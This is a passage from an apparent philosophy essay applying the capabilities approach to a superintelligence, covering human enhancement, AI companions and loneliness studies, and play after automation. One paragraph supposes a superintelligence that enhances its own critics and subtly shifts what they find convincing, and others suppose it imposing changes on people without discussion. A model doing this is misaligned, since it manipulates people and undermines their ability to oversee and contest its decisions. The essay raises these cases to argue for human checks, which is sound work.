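Anyone who says that ending the human form of life is wrong in itself will find it hard to say whom it wrongs if each generation is content with the change. Contentment isn't decisive, though. Blackford points out that the inhabitants of *Brave New World* like their society, and readers are still right to find it repugnant. But the clearest wrongs are in how a change comes about. A superintelligence would wrong people if it steered them towards a life they would have rejected, or left them no way back. It could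 also wrong those who stayed as they were. Nussbaum shares the fear in *From Chance to Choice* that religious or ethnic groups might design their children to have the traits each group admires, until there were separate kinds of human being. These kinds might no longer have enough needs in common for one list of capabilities to describe what they owed each other.

### Enhancement without a species norm

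Sen's version of the approach has no species norm. For him, a capability matters if people have reason to value it, even if no human has ever had it. Someone who can choose to live 85 years or 200 has more freedom than someone who can live only 85, just as Irena's capability set was larger than Dara's. Sen's approach also explains Bill's complaint, because the same abilities can give a person fewer real opportunities when everyone around him has greater abilities.

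For this reason, Sen need not treat every new enhancement as a gain. Before the treatment exists, people can live 85 years among others who do the same. Afterwards, they can live 200 years, or 85 years among people who live 200. Someone who chooses the shorter life may now die while her childhood friends are still in the first half of theirs. Because the original option is gone, neither set of options contains the other. Comparing them depends on how much people value what they have lost. Most would probably still prefer the new set, but Sen would want them to discuss it first, and a superintelligence that released the treatment overnight would make that decision for them.

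Sen's approach also protects less against gradual change than Nussbaum's does. If the public came to value merging minds after free and informed discussion, Sen would have little reason to object, while Nussbaum could say that these people had given up practical reason. But her objection would convince only those who still think practical reason matters.

### Keeping up with a superintelligence

Enhancement might seem most necessary for politics. If nobody could understand the superintelligence's reasons for a decision, nobody could contest it effectively, so people might have a claim to whatever enhancement they needed to understand those reasons.

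It matters whether the difficulty is volume or depth. Suppose the system makes 1,000 important decisions a year and checking the reasons for each takes 250 hours. That is 250,000 hours of work, and a year has only 8,760 hours. Making one person ten times faster would cut the work to 25,000 hours, still almost three times the hours in a year. A thousand unenhanced people could check all the decisions if each took one. So an assembly that divides the work would handle volume better than enhancement would.

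An assembly can't help if no unenhanced person can understand the system's reasons. Enhancement might help, but the system could presumably improve itself faster than it improved people, so they might never catch up. The system would also be designing the minds of its own critics, who would find it hard to detect a small change in what they found convincing. It would be safer to let the system make public decisions only for reasons that unenhanced people can check, with help if necessary. This would rule out some good policies, but citizenship wouldn't depend on being enhanced.

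A free offer of enhancement can become compulsory without anyone ordering it. Nussbaum discusses a small version of this in sport. If anabolic steroids damage health, and so many athletes take them that the others can't compete successfully without them, each athlete is nominally free to refuse but has in effect lost the choice. She would ban the steroids for the same reason that boxing requires gloves. Memory enhancement could similarly take away Bill's choice about what kind of mind to have, even if it were perfectly safe.

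Banning safe enhancements would deprive many people of something good, so a ban makes sense mainly for enhancements that only put one person ahead of another. For the rest, a superintelligence could keep refusal possible by making sure people who refused still reached every threshold on the list. Bill would need work he could do with the memory he has, public meetings at a pace he could follow, and probably some friends who had also refused. A separate town for people like him would help, as Amish communities help their members, provided he could leave it and wasn't living there because the rest of the world had become unusable for him.

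Children can't refuse enhancement for themselves, and a parent who turns down the 200-year treatment for a baby may shorten the child's life by more than a century. The system should therefore prefer treatments that also work in adulthood, so that the decision can wait until then. If only early treatment worked, the child's claim to a long life would probably outweigh the parents' objection. Changes to personality or intelligence are different because the child would have no earlier self whose wishes they could later compare with the changes, and parents who choose them may mostly be following fashion.

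### Which conclusion the norm supports

Whether anyone has a claim to enhancement depends on why Sesha has a claim to language. If the reason is that humans have typically had language, the norm is fixed and nobody has a claim to more. But if the reason is that she must live among people who use it, the norm changes as the abilities of those people change. Nussbaum's argument about the chimpanzees relies on the second reason, so a superintelligence that followed her reasoning would owe enhancement to people who couldn't otherwise live as equals.

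Researchers could find out whether anyone is in that position. They could compare people who refused an enhancement in towns where many had accepted it with similar people in towns where nobody had it. If the refusers found work, won elections and kept their friends about as often, others' enhancement would not have raised the level of ability anyone needs, and the system would owe them nothing further on this ground. If they did worse, the next step would be to change the rules or provide aids and see whether the gap closed. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that they had a claim to the enhancement itself.

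It is hard to test whether an enhancement would end the human form of life. Volunteers could try a reversible version, return to their former state, and say whether they would go back. Their testimony would count for more than that of people still enhanced, because an enhancement might change what people value as well as what they can do. It would also help to know whether enhanced people still understood the grief and affection of the unenhanced, and whether the two groups could argue about how to live. This evidence would not persuade someone who thinks the human form of life is valuable whatever its members prefer, but it would show which changes could wait. A superintelligence that could extend everyone's life would give people plenty of time to try reversible changes first.

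## Whether AI can supply affiliation and play

Two hundred healthy years would be worth little to someone with no friends and nothing enjoyable to do. Affiliation and play are on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, and a superintelligence could try to supply them directly by befriending people and inventing games for them. It might succeed, only help people find these things for themselves, or make them harder to find.

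Nussbaum's entry for affiliation has two parts. The first is being able to live "with and toward others", which includes showing concern for other human beings and imagining their situation. The second is having the social bases of self-respect and equal standing. Play is being able "to laugh, to play, to enjoy recreational activities".

The first part of Nussbaum's description of affiliation mentions other human beings, so read literally, it rules AI out as a partner. But she wrote it before people could have long conversations with machines, so her wording is little help in deciding whether an AI could be one. A more useful question is what makes human company valuable and whether an AI could offer the same thing.

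### A friend who could say no

On one view, a friend must be able to care, to refuse and to be hurt. Suppose Rima talks every evening to an AI companion that remembers everything she tells it. If nothing in the system cares about her, its kind words don't express anyone's concern. Fortune (2026) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley, who thinks a chatbot can't create a meaningful sense of connection because "there's nothing there". Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2002 that owners of robot pets could benefit much from them only by deceiving themselves about what they had.

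The ability to refuse matters because Rima's human friend could have spent Friday with somebody else, so his coming shows that he values her company. A companion that can't decline gives her no such evidence. And if nothing can go badly for the companion, Rima can't look after it, so she can't show it concern, which is half of what Nussbaum describes.

A superintelligence might have feelings, and could then meet all three conditions, but it would also have its own interests. It would be wrong to create a being that can suffer and make it want only to please Rima. If it were free to refuse her company, it might choose to spend its time with others.

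The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2019 that robots could be friends in the full sense. He pointed out that people can't look directly into a human friend's mind either, so they judge friends by how they consistently behave, and could judge robots the same way. This is a fair challenge, but people have more evidence about one another because they have similar bodies and brains. Developers can train a chatbot to write like a friend whether or not it cares about anyone, so its friendly behaviour is weaker evidence that it cares.

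Another reply is that the capabilities approach is concerned with Rima's opportunities. If she could easily see her friends but would rather spend the evening with her companion, she still has the capability for affiliation, and nobody has grounds to interfere. This seems right, and it makes it less urgent to decide whether the companion is a true friend. But if Rima is bedridden and nobody visits, she lacks the opportunity to be with other people, however much the companion improves her evenings. Because of the ban on trade-offs, the system would still owe her that opportunity.

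AI could do more for the second part of affiliation. A superintelligence could stop employers and landlords from discriminating, and it could be equally courteous to everyone. It would have more trouble making people feel that others need them, especially if it met every need before they could.

### Care robots

Capability theorists first took up these questions when writing about the care of older people. In 2010 Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued that robot caregivers could expand the freedom of both those who receive care and those who give it, provided the robots supplemented human care rather than replacing it. A machine that helps a man wash and dress frees him from waiting for his daughter's help and lets her visit because she wants to see him.

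In 2014, Amanda Sharkey applied Nussbaum's list to robots that assist older people, monitor them or keep them company. She found that the same technology could enlarge or reduce someone's capabilities. For example, a robot that gets a frail woman out of the house may bring her more human contact, while a companion robot may bring her less if her family stops visiting because of it.

Borenstein and Pearson mostly treat robots as a means to other things. Nancy Jecker comes closer to counting their company as part of what people are owed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, she argued that societies should make sociable robots reasonably available to isolated older people, partly because the robots could support affiliation. She has made a similar case for giving older people with disabilities access to sex robots, since Nussbaum's list includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction.

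Some evidence suggests that such robots help. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom had a care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group compared with the others. Studies of other robots had less clear results, and people interviewed in London and Osaka worried that a robot would replace human contact.

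Jecker's proposal is most convincing when people would otherwise have no company. A care home with two nurses on the night shift may have nothing better to offer than a robot. This justification would be much weaker for a superintelligence that had taken over most paid work, because millions of people would then have time to visit. The superintelligence could find out who would enjoy visiting whom and drive them there.

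Robotics researchers have seldom started from a list like Nussbaum's. Williams and Wen (2021), in *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, checked 17 research papers from a 2020 meeting on AI and human-robot interaction. Even on a generous reading, only five had aims that matched any of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Four of these concerned affiliation, and the fifth, about children undergoing medical procedures, concerned play.

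### What companions do for loneliness

The experiments most favourable to AI companions are short. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 |
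| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as the person did, though the person was a stranger and each group had fewer than 60 people. In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 afterwards. A group without a chatbot scored between 33 and 37 on three of those days, so there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next session.

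Trials that ran for weeks found less benefit. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain both changes. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and less sociable than light users, but participants chose how long to talk, and the heaviest users may have talked more because they were lonely.

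In a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The trial varied how strongly the model was steered to befriend people. The friendlier versions made people more attached and more inclined to seek AI company in future, but did not detectably improve their emotional or social health. People at first rated these versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but the difference had fallen to 4 points by the twentieth session. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

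*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester students either texted a random fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the students did and put people in a better mood. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suspects that AI companions fall short because they don't give people the chance to return support. Li's explanation, which the trial didn't test, fits the argument that a friend must be someone who can benefit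 from concern.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games over three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants' social health did not differ overall between the two groups, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for an evening without doing much about its causes. This may be too pessimistic for very isolated people, who can't meet others as easily as first-year students can. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between using a companion and well-being was strongest among the loneliest. A superintelligence would also be much better company than the models in these trials. It might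 end the feeling of loneliness, and a low loneliness score would then be very weak evidence of whether someone had friends.

### When everyone else stays in

Rima can sleep or read without anyone's cooperation, but she can have a human friend only if another person wants to be one. Her capability for friendship therefore depends on what other people choose, so AI companions could reduce it even if she never used one.

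Suppose Rima knows 20 people, each of whom has a 20% chance of being willing to go out on any given Friday. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will say yes is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If they all get AI companions they enjoy and each person's chance falls to 5%, Rima's chance of finding someone drops to 64%. At 1% each, it drops to 18%. Her friends haven't wronged her, since they are free to stay home, and each may be enjoying the evening. But they have all become less able to find human company, even on nights when they want it.

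Nussbaum says that capabilities belong first to individuals and only derivatively to groups, so this would be a loss to Rima and to each of her friends separately. She also says that protecting affiliation means protecting the institutions that nourish it. For a superintelligence, that might mean keeping choirs, cafés and weekly dinners going even when few people asked for them, because a person who wants a choir can't create one alone.

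*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already provides some evidence of this sort of displacement. The researchers paid 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Compared with the control group, the two-week group became less lonely and met more people in person, with no detectable difference in time spent working. In about 8% of written comments, people said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. So an assistant can remove occasions for contact even if it never offers friendship. The fall in loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants also knew how long they had to abstain, and people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a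 week may not be typical.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their companions at the follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. The study was observational, so some users may have turned to companions because they already had little company.

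Using AI can also change whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed preferences in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Over the 28 days, the share of people who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 76% (people could choose both). Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. These are stated preferences, and people may act differently in practice. But a change of this size among Rima's acquaintances would matter to her, whatever she preferred herself.

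AI companions could also improve human relationships. Someone who stays with an unkind partner for fear of being alone could leave more easily, and their remaining friendships would be more freely chosen. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, a 2026 interview study, some young adults said that an AI relationship had taught them conversational skills, and one called it "a trial run" for human ones, though a minority felt less comfortable with people afterwards. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what they wanted from a partner. Higher expectations may help people avoid bad relationships, but if everyone compares human partners with a machine that is never tired or busy, fewer people will seem good enough.

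Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, considered this problem in his "Fun Theory" posts of 2008 and 2009. In one, a short story, a superintelligence separates men from women and gives everybody a made-to-order partner. In another, *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he argues that it would be better to help men and women make each other happy than to give each a simpler substitute. A superintelligence could similarly help Rima by introducing people who would get on, helping to settle quarrels and looking after the children on Friday night.

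None of these trials measured what happened to the participants' friends. To find out, researchers could offer good AI companions in half of the student halls at a university and study the students who never used one. If those students found it harder to get company than non-users in the other halls, companions would be shrinking other people's opportunities. If they found it just as easy, the worry would be mostly unfounded for companions of that quality. Researchers could also follow users for several years to see whether practice with an AI led to more human friendships. Neither study would show whether a companion can be a friend, because that depends on whether it can care about anyone or be harmed.

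### Games when nothing needs doing

AI can more plausibly supply play than affiliation, because the capabilities list doesn't require play to involve a human partner. People can laugh at a machine's jokes and enjoy a game it invented. A system that did the housework would also give many people more time for play.

An AI system can spoil play by being too helpful. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole. Carrying it there would be easiest, but she accepts rules against this because without them there would be no golf. A superintelligence could build the course, coach her and find her an equally skilled opponent, but if it put the ball in the hole for her, she would no longer be playing.

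Hurka used this definition in a 2006 essay to explain why games are worth playing even though their goals are trivial. Success is difficult, which makes it an achievement, and players choose the game partly because it is difficult, so they value a good thing for what makes it good. Tasioulas replied that this account gives play itself too small a role. His objection fits Nussbaum's wording, which begins with laughter. Children splashing in a puddle are playing, though they aren't achieving anything difficult.

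Suits also imagined a utopia in which machines do everything useful, and concluded that only games would be left. One of its inhabitants builds houses and another does science, but since machines could supply the houses and the answers, both are playing games. Suits's main character, the Grasshopper, fears that people who discovered they were only playing games would think their lives worthless.

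Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) is more hopeful. He argues that most paid work is bad for people and that a life of games and freely chosen communities could be a good one. He prefers this to turning people into cyborgs to keep competing with machines. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem beyond work. If a pill could keep people fit and a machine could put knowledge into their heads, exercise and study would lose much of their practical point. Bostrom replies that people would still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. They could also adopt artificial purposes, goals they set themselves that only their own effort can achieve.

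Yudkowsky agrees that people need harder and better challenges rather than none, but he worries more about people living alongside far superior minds. *Amputation of Destiny* discusses Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where vastly superior AIs run a generous society and humans are no longer the main characters. Yudkowsky would prefer not to create such minds as fellow members of human society. If he is right, the presence of someone who could always do the work better harms people's sense of purpose more than the lack of necessary work does.

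Suits's conclusion depends on the assumption that his utopia has already solved people's problems with one another. If the argument about Rima's Friday is right, no machine could do this alone, because friendship requires other people to choose it. People would also still do many other things that aren't games. When a town council runs a school that the superintelligence could run better, part of what the councillors want is for the town to decide how to teach its children. There is no more efficient way to get that than by deciding, so the councillors haven't chosen an unnecessary obstacle, though it may look as if they have.

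Play therefore wouldn't have to give people's lives all their meaning, and Nussbaum's list doesn't ask it to.

### Chess after the engines

Chess is an example of a game at which machines have become much better than people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 points to 2. A free program on a phone can now beat any human player. For some years, teams of humans and computers could outplay computers alone, but people now add little or nothing to the strongest programs.

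People kept playing chess after engines surpassed them. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, had more than 10 million users in a single day the following month, and passed 200 million members in 2025. Many of the registered accounts are inactive, and much of the growth came from the pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. The figures are still strong evidence that being far outclassed by a machine doesn't stop people from enjoying a game, though they don't show that engines made chess more popular.

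Engines have also helped players. Any amateur can now study with one for as long as they like, although engines have made cheating much easier. Machines overtook people at Go in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950 and found that, after machines overtook them, professionals made markedly better decisions and tried more new ideas.

The best players may be affected differently. Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Most players had never expected to be the best in the world, so they lost much less. In *Dunbar's Function*, another Fun Theory post, Yudkowsky suggests that people are happier comparing themselves with a small group than with everyone on Earth. A superintelligence could help by staying out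 of human tournaments, as engines already do.

Chess is an easy case, because hardly anyone ever played it to be useful. A harder test would be an activity that people valued partly for its results, such as translating poems or making furniture. Researchers could record how much time amateurs spent on it and how much they enjoyed it, before and after machines surpassed them. If they carried on as happily as chess players have, AI would have taken over the useful part of the activity without ending the play. If many gave up, free time and good equipment would not be enough to secure the capability for play, and a superintelligence might have to leave some activities entirely to people.

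It is also unclear whether people can enjoy play for decades if they never have to work. Most chess players have jobs or studies to return to. Long-term studies of people who inherited fortunes or retired very early could show whether they keep taking up difficult pastimes or drift into easy ones, and whether those with friends to play with do better. These people still live in a world where others need to work, so the results would be only a rough guide. A society gradually automating its work could learn more by shortening the working week in some towns first and seeing how people there used the extra time.
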